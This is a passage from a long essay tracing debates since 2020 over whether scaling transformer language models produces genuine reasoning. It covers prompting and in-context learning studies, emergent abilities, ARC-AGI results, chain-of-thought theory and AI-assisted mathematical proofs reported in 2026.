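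In one sample, GPT-3 summarised the plot of the sixth Harry Potter film. Bellatrix kills Dumbledore, the headmaster, but Harry later wakes up to find him in the hospital wing, and the text ends as a cheerful film review. Nost predicted that Dumbledore would still die and come back in GPT-4's stories, only "a little less often". He gave no rate, so even one such story in a thousand would fit his prediction. His more interesting claim was that the failures would be just as senseless when they came. A student who gets half the answers right on a maths test has usually learned half the methods. A language model might know all of them and fail at random, or fail because the question says "solve for X" instead of "find X", or make one slip and then go on imitating a weak student. Branwen had used nearly the same mistake as the Dumbledore one as an example of what a model learns to avoid only when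 its loss is already low. Both expected such mistakes to become rarer with scale, but they disagreed about whether making them less often amounts to understanding.

### What a prompt measures

Nostalgebraist thought that prompting greatly understates what a language model of any size could do, because training rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, not for showing its abilities. A mouse that knows its way through a maze will show it if there is food at the end. But if a text is by somebody who can't add, a language model is rewarded for continuing it with wrong sums, even if the model can add.

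He also thought that prompting makes the gains from scale look larger than they are. To answer well, a model has to guess what the writer of the prompt wants and then do it. Larger models are better at both, but people tend to attribute their higher scores entirely to being better at doing the task. He preferred tests that give the model a direct signal of what counts as success, either by fine-tuning it on the task or by making it part of a reinforcement learning agent that needs the ability being tested to earn its reward.

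Fine-tuned BERT-Large had come close to GPT-3 on many tasks despite being far smaller. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores suggested, he wrote, or its extra parameters had added hardly any intelligence, and no one knew which. In November 2021 he added a note saying that "no one knows" was wrong. That March, a paper had introduced P-tuning, a method that replaces the wording of a prompt with numbers that training adjusts for the task. With P-tuning, GPT models were competitive on SuperGLUE with BERT models of similar size. This undercuts his earlier estimate that a GPT model had to be about a hundred times larger than BERT to compete, and it supports his view that few-shot prompts greatly understated GPT-3's abilities. But he knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3, so he still couldn't tell how much the extra parameters had added.

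OpenAI researchers had reported "phases of learning" in models that had to name the first and second US presidents. The smallest models gave neither right answer much probability. Models with around 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only models with around 3 billion got both right. Nost suspected the question format caused these errors. In a small test, he gave models a plain list of presidents with their dates in office and measured the probability they gave the first token of each new name. The small GPT-2 models rarely ranked the right token first, but often ranked it in their top ten.

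That is some evidence of gradual learning, since a token is unlikely to reach the top ten by luck in a vocabulary of about 50,000. But it doesn't quite show that small models have learned the order of the presidents. Several presidents were called James or John, so a model can get the first token into its top ten just from how common these names are. The list also gives the model all the earlier presidents, which OpenAI's question did not. Nost warned that the result might not carry over to other prompts, and he never finished that part of the draft.

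### Do the examples teach the task or only identify it?

If a model's results depend on both its ability and its guess about what the prompt is asking for, the examples in a few-shot prompt may mostly improve the guess. Translating French is a good test of this, because a model can't learn French from a few dozen pairs of sentences. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested several prompts for translating French into English on two of OpenAI's smaller models, Babbage and Curie, which have an estimated 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with one by a person.

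| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Names of the two languages and colons, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| The same, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| The same, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |

With OpenAI's prompt, ten examples added about 9 points to each model's score. With the simpler prompt, ten examples barely changed the score and a single example lowered it, because the models sometimes treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story. The pseudonymous writer janus expanded on these results in a blog post, finding that when a prompt without examples failed, the model had often produced a blank line or more French instead of a translation. When it did translate, it seemed to do so about as well as it did with examples.

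This suggests that much of the gain from examples came from a poor starting prompt, but it doesn't prove that examples are useless, even for translation. OpenAI had published a score of 36.4 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 64 examples. No prompt that Reynolds and McDonell tried on Curie reached that, and they could not run so many examples themselves. janus also found that larger models got more out of the instruction alone. OpenAI had emphasized that examples help larger models more, which nost compared to praising a friend's sharp hearing because she always hears you the second time. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes, 2023) later pointed the same way. It altered the example translations and found that damage to the original sentences had surprisingly little effect, while damage to the translations could make the output much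 worse.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) took the idea further by giving models examples with random labels. A normal prompt for judging film reviews includes example reviews correctly labelled "positive" or "negative". With random labels, a glowing review might be marked "negative", but the model still had to judge a new review correctly. The researchers tested models from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3 on 26 sets of questions, each with a few answers to choose from. The random labels usually lowered scores by less than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points when the model sorted texts into categories and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions.

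Other changes lowered scores more. Several models lost between 3 and 16 points when the researchers replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, and replacing the labels with random English words had a similar effect when the models were run in the usual way. So the examples helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed. Using more than eight examples made little difference, which could be why GPT-3's average on SuperGLUE had risen so slowly after the first example. The evidence on GPT-3 itself is more limited than on the smaller models because it was expensive to run, and the researchers tried it on only six of the 26 datasets.

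In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues found that the effect of the labels in a prompt depends on the model's scale. Instead of randomising the labels, they flipped them, marking positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive". A model that learns from these examples will misjudge new reviews and score well below 50%, while one that ignores them will still judge correctly. As more of the labels were flipped, GPT-3's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but no lower. The accuracy of a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels.

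OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002, which also had extra training to follow instructions, so we can't tell from that result whether size made the difference. Google's PaLM models are better evidence because they differ only in size. The small ones kept to the labels' usual meanings, while accuracy in the PaLM family went as low as 31% when every label was flipped. The researchers also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn which word went with which kind of text only from the examples. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than chance, but the one with 540 billion did much better.

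I would count this against the claim that scale only removes noise, because smaller models hardly followed the flipped rule at all, rather than following it unreliably. Swapping two words is a very simple rule, though, and the old meanings still strongly influenced the models' answers. PaLM models with extra training on instructions never got below the level of guessing. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that other models also usually did significantly worse with flipped labels, even with as many examples as would fit in the prompt.

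In 2024, NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* discussed a much harder case. Google had reported that its Gemini 1.5 model could translate Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, at close to human level when given a grammar book and other materials in its prompt. Nost's point about French doesn't apply here, because the model had seen next to no Kalamang in training and must have got most of what it needed from the prompt. It's less clear that it learned from the explanations of grammar, since grammar books also contain many translated sentences, which work much like the examples in a few-shot prompt.

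### Addition in base 9

The closest thing to the proposed test of made-up arithmetic came three years later. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed the rules slightly. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 45 and 36, you add 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 82, where ordinary addition gives 81.

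They gave GPT-4 a thousand sums in each base. The table shows the percentage it got right:

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, with 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

When asked which number comes next in base 9, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, so it had not simply misunderstood the question. Yet it got fewer than a quarter of base-9 sums right when it answered directly. An early version of Anthropic's Claude got 99.8% of sums right in base 10 but only 0.2% in base 9.

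The results fit some of nostalgebraist's predictions for a general reasoner and not others. GPT-4 did far better than chance in every base, since a random guess at a two-digit sum is right about once in a hundred tries. But without examples, it scored far below its level in base 10. His third prediction was that complexity would matter more than resemblance to ordinary addition. Base 9 is hardly more complicated than base 8, and it is closer to base 10, but GPT-4 did far worse in it, which looks more like memory than reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the difference, because programmers use bases 8 and 16 and hardly anyone writes about 9 or 11.

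Sixteen worked examples, however, raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, with the fifth to sixteenth adding almost 9 points. They must have done more than identify the task, because the prompt already named the base and GPT-4 mostly knew what it meant. Each example also set out the steps of the calculation, so GPT-4 could copy the procedure rather than discover it. Still, the examples taught it to do something it had mostly been getting wrong. Whether examples teach a model a new skill or remind it of one it already has seems to depend on how familiar the task is, since they mostly serve as reminders when the task is sorting film reviews.

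The other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs when it reasoned step by step, but only 24.8% when the rules said that lists start at position 1 instead of 0. Wu and colleagues did not test people on the altered tasks, and people would probably make mistakes on them too, at least when in a hurry. The models that were best at the normal tasks were usually also best at the altered ones, which suggests that some of the skill carries over. The researchers concluded that the same model can both reason and recite.

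### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Nost had written that it was very hard to find a point where scaling "flips a switch". He partly withdrew this claim in a note in November 2021. He had not known about BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests written by many researchers. In a video presentation in May 2021, its organisers had shown two tasks on which models improved smoothly with size and two on which performance rose sharply at around 100 billion parameters.

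A year later, Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a typical graph, the score stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rises steeply. GPT-3's accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition and subtraction, and at 175 billion for sums with four or five digits. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters scored no better than chance, and models with 70 billion or more did much better.

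Their list also includes WiC, the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance. OpenAI had suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design was the cause, but PaLM also processes text from left to right, and its 540-billion-parameter version scored well above chance. This result counted against nostalgebraist's view that GPT-3's flat curve was a sign of a permanent limit. But Matt Brockman's rewritten prompt had already closed half of GPT-3's gap on WiC, so some of the ability was present at 175 billion parameters, and part of PaLM's gain may have come from interpreting the question better.

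In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, gives a perfect answer about 3% of the time. At 70% accuracy per token, the score is 17%, at 90% it is 59%, and at 99% it is 95%. Accuracy per token can therefore improve steadily while the score stays low and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how much of each answer was right, improvement on addition problems became gradual and predictable, Quanta Magazine reported in 2024.

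The same arithmetic applies to GPT-3's best-known jump. Its score on three-digit addition rose nearly tenfold, from 8.4% at 13 billion parameters to 80.4% at 175 billion. If we treat each answer as three digits that are right or wrong independently, accuracy per digit roughly doubled, from about 44% to 93%. That is still a big improvement, but it came with a large increase in model size.

Jason Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They looked at six of their BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the right answers was already falling in small models whose scores hadn't moved. They doubted that scoring explained everything, though, because some of the jumps were on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer to get perfectly right. Later studies found other cases that survive a change of measure:

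- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during training. Performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved. The same thing happened when the researchers used the probability of the right answer, which can rise by any small amount, instead of counting correct choices.
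- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small addition models whose training differed only in its random starting point. The results fell into separate clusters, with some models good at longer sums and others bad at them, even on a continuous measure of error. A jump in such an ability can mean that larger models are more likely to land in the good cluster.
- *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. No choice of measure removes that limit.

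These results count against the strongest form of the mirage argument. They also count against nost's picture of a model that becomes passable at everything as early as possible, since some skills evidently aren't learned in small steps. The first result also supports Branwen's side in a way that the graphs from 2020 could not, because it ties new abilities to particular levels of the loss. However, it still doesn't let anyone predict the loss at which an untested ability will appear.

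Researchers disagree partly because they define "emergent" differently. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly, and others when nobody trained the model for it. Translation in GPT-3 was emergent only in the second sense, because it improved smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, also covers researchers who think the reported abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the prompt, which is close to what nostalgebraist suspected in 2020. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail test but rises smoothly on a finer one. The finer test is better for forecasting because it gives some warning. But people who want to use the model need the whole answer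 to be right, so a rise from 8% to 80% on the pass-or-fail test can make the model useful to them.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Base 9 is unusual, but people do write about it. The ARC-AGI tests come closer to using rules that a model can't have read about. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, designed the first version, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. As when finding out what @ means, the solver has to work out a rule, in this case the one that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

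The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is harder for AI systems but still manageable for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the organisation that runs the tests, between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each puzzle. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two people solved, so an average person would not necessarily solve them all. The blogger ddxgz noted in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that by spring 2026 the best models were scoring close to the maximum.

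ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small interactive games. The player has to explore each game, work out how it behaves and what its goal is, and plan a way to reach that goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%. These early scores seemed to strongly support the doubters. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on another.

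The two setups differ in what the model can carry from one step to the next. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes down, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. The other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. In August, OpenAI said that an earlier model did much better with such settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply that a setup built specially for the test is unfair but general settings available to every customer are fine. By that standard, the 99.9% is a fair measure of what GPT-6 Astra can do. The 37-point difference between the two setups also illustrates nost's complaint that a test of a language model measures the test setup along with the model.

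These scores settle part of the question from 2020. An AI system built around a language model can now work out the rules of games it has never seen, which is harder than the made-up arithmetic would have been. So it is no longer plausible that such systems can only recognise tasks from their training text, or that they will be smart only in the ways GPT-2 was.

But the scores are weak evidence about whether larger text predictors would have done as well through scale alone. Unlike GPT-3, current models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text, and they write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Nobody has published a test of a plain text predictor of similar size on the same games, which would be needed to separate the effect of scale from the effect of everything developers have added since.

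## Can a transformer reason its way to something new?

Unlike the models that mastered those games, GPT-3 could not do extra computation for a harder token. It used the same amount whether it was finishing a nursery rhyme or a proof. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes (2020) argued that this and other features of the design might prevent a transformer of any size from reaching general AI.

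Byrnes was then studying AI safety and the brain in his spare time. He said his confidence was very low, and he nearly deleted the post instead of publishing it. In the comments he added that his picture of intelligence might be wrong, and that even if it was right, he might have misjudged where transformers fit into it. According to a 2023 note, readers should not assume that he still agrees with most of the post. He mainly wanted to show that the question was open and that "obviously yes" was a bad answer.

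### Tree search and the million-fold penalty

His first example was tree search. A chess program that uses it tries a move, the possible replies, and the answers to those replies, then works back from the resulting positions to judge the first move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, combines this search with a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. DeepMind's engineers wrote the search themselves, so the network did not have to discover it during training.

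Some kinds of network can imitate any computer, so in principle a network could learn to search by itself. But Byrnes guessed that the learned search might run a million times slower than one written by engineers. The network would have to use the chip's parallel arithmetic to imitate a step-by-step computer, and then use that computer to imitate a search that could have run in parallel. If general intelligence needs even one computation of this kind, scaling up a network alone would not be a practical way to get it, though a network with that computation added by engineers might still work.

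People who expected scaling to succeed often cited the Bitter Lesson, an observation by the AI researcher Rich Sutton that general methods which use a lot of computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Byrnes agreed with Sutton but denied the converse, that any general method will solve any problem given enough computation. The simplest kind of neural network, for example, is a general method, but no amount of computation makes it as good with language as a transformer.

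Branwen disputed the example, pointing out that researchers had already built TreeQN, a network that constructs and searches its own tree with nothing like a million-fold slowdown. Branwen also thought that AlphaZero's network played very well with the search switched off, and that a larger network with more training could close the remaining gap. Byrnes gave way on the wording and claimed instead that any particular design can do some computations only very inefficiently. This is much harder to dispute, but it leaves open whether general AI needs the computations that transformers do badly.

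Another commenter thought Branwen had overstated the case. DeepMind's paper on MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, included no tests of it at chess or Go without search, and an earlier Go program had been much weaker without search. In a later experiment on a small Go board, as this commenter read it, MuZero without search played worse than a program at the level of a strong amateur. A network could learn to do some of what search does, but in 2020 search still helped a lot.

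Byrnes and Branwen disagreed less than their argument suggests. Byrnes laid out six positions, from "scale up literally any network and nothing else" to "general AI will look nothing like a neural network", and divided his own belief among the middle four. Branwen's view was closer to the third position, that present designs need some tweaks, than to the second. He reasoned that researchers find out what works by trial and error, so they need enough computing power for many failed training runs as well as the one that succeeds.

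### Thinking as a search among small models

Byrnes's positive proposal came from his reading about the brain. He described a system for recognising handwritten digits that works in the opposite direction from an ordinary image classifier, which goes straight from the pixels to an answer. The system contains a small model for each of the ten digits, which has learned what pictures of that digit look like. Given a new picture, the system calculates how well each model explains it and picks the digit whose model explains it best.

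He thought the human cortex does something similar by combining models from an enormous stock. The models for "purple" and "jar" make compatible predictions, so they combine into a model of a purple jar. The models for "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other, so they don't combine. If a friend mentions a banana blanket, you search for a second or two for a way to combine the two models, and probably settle on a blanket with pictures of bananas.

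A search like this improves the longer it runs, which is why a camouflaged animal can suddenly appear after you stare at a photograph for a minute. It also lets a thinker work forward when working backward would be hopeless. Anyone who knows calculus can say what happens if you differentiate both sides of an equation, but it is far harder to say immediately which first step leads to the proof of a theorem. People usually find that step by trying several.

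Byrnes guessed that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this process, with each layer doing roughly one round of the exchange between models. This made him more generous to it than many doubters were. He believed strongly that it had captured human-like concepts and could combine them in a human-like way. But he expected the imitation to hold only within the range of the training data and to break down in strange ways outside it, though he wasn't too sure about the second part. He also expected a transformer to need far more examples than a system built for this kind of search, and so to have trouble forming lasting new concepts, which is a separate question about memory. He worried less about GPT-3's lack of a body, eyes or rewards, because he supposed OpenAI just hadn't added them yet.

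Most of this rested on two conjectures, one about the cortex and one about how GPT-3 works internally, and Byrnes admitted that he had not worked out the second in detail. A sympathetic commenter pointed out that he had described how people may think without showing that a general AI must think that way. Another offered to bet that the first general AI would contain "a very GPT-like module" that was critical but only part of the system. Byrnes thought this possible, but replied that new methods sometimes replace old ones entirely, and that GPT-3 itself contained no parts from earlier language software.

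### Ninety-six layers and a scratchpad

Byrnes's objection about depth doesn't depend on this theory of the brain. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each working on the output of the one before, so it can do at most 96 layers' worth of steps in a row to choose a token. Other operations happen side by side within each layer, but those can't build on one another. A person who finds a problem hard can think for another hour. Byrnes wrote that if a transformer more or less simulates the first 100 milliseconds of human thought, "that's all you can ever get."

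A commenter answered that when GPT-3 got a question wrong because it had to answer at once, it sometimes got it right if the prompt encouraged it to talk the problem through. The model's output can serve as a scratchpad, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A second commenter noted that a model with a scratchpad could also write commands for an ordinary computer to do the calculations that neural networks do badly, but was unsure in 2020 whether GPT-3 could manage that.

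Byrnes accepted that writing ideas down would help somewhat, but he doubted that it would let a model keep building new ideas on top of one another. If a model needs all 96 of its layers to develop an idea and then writes it down, it starts again at the first layer for the next word. It might need 30 layers to recover the idea from the text, and the remaining 66 might be too few to extend it, let alone build a hierarchy of ideas on it. He concluded that going more than one or two steps beyond the concepts in the training data would require putting the new ideas into the weights.

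The commenter asked why 66 layers should be too few, and what would happen in a later GPT with many more. Byrnes agreed that more layers would allow more steps, but said that inventing a gadget might take 500 insights, most of which depend on earlier ones. He thought there was a limit but didn't know where it was. He added that "maybe all bets are off" if the transformer had "recurrency", meaning that its output fed back into its own computation.

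A model that reads what it has written comes close to meeting that condition. Inside a transformer, each layer at a new token can use results from earlier tokens only if lower layers produced them. A result that first appears in layer 80 cannot be used by the first 80 layers of any later token. If the model writes that result down, later tokens can use it from layer one. Each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, but the model can write as many tokens as its context window allows. With 2,000 tokens, a network with GPT-3's 96 layers can do up to 192,000 layers of computation in sequence.

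The disagreement is then about how many layers the model needs to reread a note. If each idea takes more layers to understand than the ideas it builds on, the model runs out of layers after a few levels, as Byrnes feared. If a good note takes about 30 layers to understand, however much work went into it, the other 66 are available every time and the chain can continue. Mathematicians rely on notes of the second kind, since they can use a lemma somebody else has proved without repeating the proof.

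### What written steps add, in theory

Conway's Game of Life shows why the number of sequential steps matters. A fixed rule updates a grid of cells, each alive or dead, from one generation to the next. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Computing one generation is easy, and all the cells can be updated at once. But each generation depends on the one before, and nobody knows a general shortcut to the thousandth generation.

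A transformer that must give the thousandth generation immediately has to fit the whole calculation into its layers. If it writes out every generation, it only has to apply the rule once to get the next one, but the text becomes long. A board of 20 by 20 cells takes 400 tokens at one token per cell, so GPT-3's context window would have held five generations.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) later made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, which studied how a transformer's power grows with the number of intermediate steps it can write before answering. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their results and related ones. Without written steps, a transformer with limited numerical precision can only solve a fairly small class of problems, which logicians can describe with statements such as "most positions in the text have this property". If the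 number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists treat as feasible for an ordinary computer. P includes running the Game of Life for any number of generations that grows no faster than a polynomial. Li and colleagues proved that, with a chain of thought, transformers with a constant number of layers can solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

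These theorems show that the fixed number of layers is not a barrier in principle. A model with frozen weights can carry out any feasible procedure, including one that develops an idea, writes it down and builds on it 500 times. Two of Byrnes's worries remain, however. The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. They also ignore polynomial differences in running time, whereas Byrnes's point about tree search was that a possible method can still be a million times too slow.

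In 2024 developers began to train models specifically to use this extra room. OpenAI's o1, released that September, was the first prominent example. These reasoning models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. GPT-3 had learned what little step-by-step reasoning it could do from text in which people happened to explain their thinking. A reasoning model practices trying an approach, noticing that it fails and trying another, which is the longer search that Byrnes thought a transformer could never do. It is still a transformer that produces one token at a time, but it is no longer trained only to predict text.

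### Fitting a curve or finding a law

More reasoning steps don't help a model that can't come up with the right idea. In *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, delton137 (January 2022) argued that transformers have this problem because they interpolate. He thought that they fill in the gaps between examples they have seen, so they can't find laws that hold far outside those examples. Science depends on finding such laws, and he suspected that a dangerous AI would also need to find them.

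His favourite illustration was a network trained on points from the curve *y* = *x*². It does well between the points, but according to delton137, no amount of data or parameters would let it discover the formula. A simple network of this sort joins the points with straight lines and extends the last line beyond the data. If that line runs from (2, 4) to (3, 9), it rises by 5 for each unit of *x*, so at *x* = 10 the network predicts 44 instead of 100.

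He contrasted this with Galileo, who found that the time a pendulum takes to swing depends on its length, not the weight attached. That rule also applies to pendulums nobody has built yet. delton137 found it hard to believe that a future GPT could read about pendulums, work out such a rule and apply it consistently, although he noted that people had also taken a very long time to find it. As evidence, he cited GPT-3's score of 35% on a conceptual physics test at about the level of the end of school, where guessing would get 25%. A person who knew about 13% of the answers and guessed the rest would also average 35%. On college questions, GPT-3 barely beat guessing. He thought the relevant equations were probably in its training text, but were too small a part of it to take up much of the model's capacity.

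delton137 knew of an exception. In experiments on small transformers, researchers had seen networks jump to 100% accuracy on operations such as addition, after which they were following the exact rule. The researchers called this grokking. He expected it to be rare, because the network must be able to carry out the rule easily and training must also happen to find it. Any set of data fits infinitely many different functions, so he saw little reason for training to settle on the true one.

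His evidence for this was a study of the Game of Life. Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon built small convolutional networks, a type usually used for images, that could represent the game's rules exactly if given the right weights. They trained the networks on over a million random boards. The networks did not find the exact solution, and the smallest design capable of predicting even two generations ahead failed to learn to do so. Networks with several times more weights than necessary did better, but the excess they needed grew quickly with the number of generations they had to predict.

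This is good evidence that training can fail to find a rule that a network is able to follow. It has two weaknesses as evidence against language models. Springer and Kenyon's networks had to produce the final board in one pass, while a model with a scratchpad can work out one generation at a time and needs only the one-step rule. Larger networks were also more likely to succeed, apparently because they had more chances of a lucky starting point, which supports scaling.

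The curve example has a similar weakness. A network that maps one number to another can only extend the line it has fitted. A language model can find a law by writing a candidate such as "*y* = *x*²", a short and very common string, and checking it against the points. delton137's argument that many wrong functions fit the same data still applies, but testing on new data will rule out most of them. He accepted that some later GPT "or a close cousin" could be a component of a dangerous AI, so his doubt was mainly about what a text predictor could do alone.

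### Theorems as a test

By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs are a hard test for both arguments, because a long proof needs many steps that depend on earlier ones, and an open problem has no solution in the training text to copy.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Experts had considered the problem hard for eight decades. The Decoder reported that the solution used tools from a distant field, and that the mathematician Timothy Gowers would have accepted it for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the subject's top journals, "without any hesitation". But in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on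 mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It had applied known tools where nobody had thought to use them. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

If this counts as interpolation between two fields, then interpolation is not much of a limit, since a good deal of human mathematics consists of carrying a method from one field to another. This is also far from what delton137 meant when he compared deep learning to looking up the nearest known examples.

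The Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a cleaner test in October. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* yes-or-no variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three things to hold. Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero, and researchers derived a large number of other results from that assumption. OpenAI announced a faster algorithm on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

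2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

The conjecture fails because log log *n* / √(log *n*), the fraction that multiplies *n*, shrinks towards zero. It does so extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant factor left out:

- For *n* = 2^16, or 65,536, the fraction is 4/4, so nothing is gained.
- For *n* = 2^256, which is about 10^77, it is 8/16, or a half.
- For *n* = 2^65,536, it is 16/256, or a sixteenth.

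Stefan Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The algorithm is therefore useless in practice, but its discovery is still striking evidence about reasoning, because a system that only echoed its training text would have been far more likely to assume the hypothesis, as thousands of papers do, than to refute it.

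Anthropic found a refutation independently. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Staff then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. That many tokens would fill GPT-3's context window nearly 7,000 times, or allow 28,000 tokens for each of the 500 insights in Byrnes's imaginary gadget. Some may have come from parallel attempts, so the longest single chain could be much shorter. But if the model's weights stayed fixed while it worked, as they normally do, then Byrnes was wrong that a transformer could go only one or two steps past its training without changes to its weights.

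### What the systems had besides text prediction

Both companies' proofs of this result are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. This matters to the interpolation argument because curve fitting lacks a reliable way to reject a wrong answer that looks right. With Lean, a system can try many ideas and keep only those that pass the check.

Some systems also tried ideas on an enormous scale. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions, with the fluid's speed growing without limit. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, running on a model unavailable to the public. They took about 88 hours, according to The Next Web, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. Byrnes had allowed that a network might need something like tree search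 attached to it, and thousands of agents exploring different approaches arguably do that kind of search. But the network proposes the branches and does the thinking along each one, and people have to program only a small part.

Claude also had help from a mathematician in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who announced the proof on November 20, had two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding case. Claude then went far beyond what he had foreseen. The argument adapts one that Stepanov, an earlier mathematician, had used on a related problem, so here too the starting material was known. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files of the Lean version, about 17 million lines, and found no errors. A second,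 independently written checking program also found none.

People can't yet follow most of the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long in late November and still took the central inequality from 13 statements it did not prove. delton137 had described physics as applying a few powerful principles to an endless variety of cases. A proof of this length is very unlike that, although a shortened version appeared within five days and Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly.

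Understanding also lagged behind discovery at OpenAI. Besides the 3-SAT algorithm, its October 26 announcement covered a result about the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction, and another about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force between quarks. OpenAI described the manuscripts as a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

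These results refute the claim that a system built on a language model can't reason its way to new knowledge. But none of the systems was just a text predictor, so how much scale contributed is still unknown, as with the games.

### The doubt that moved

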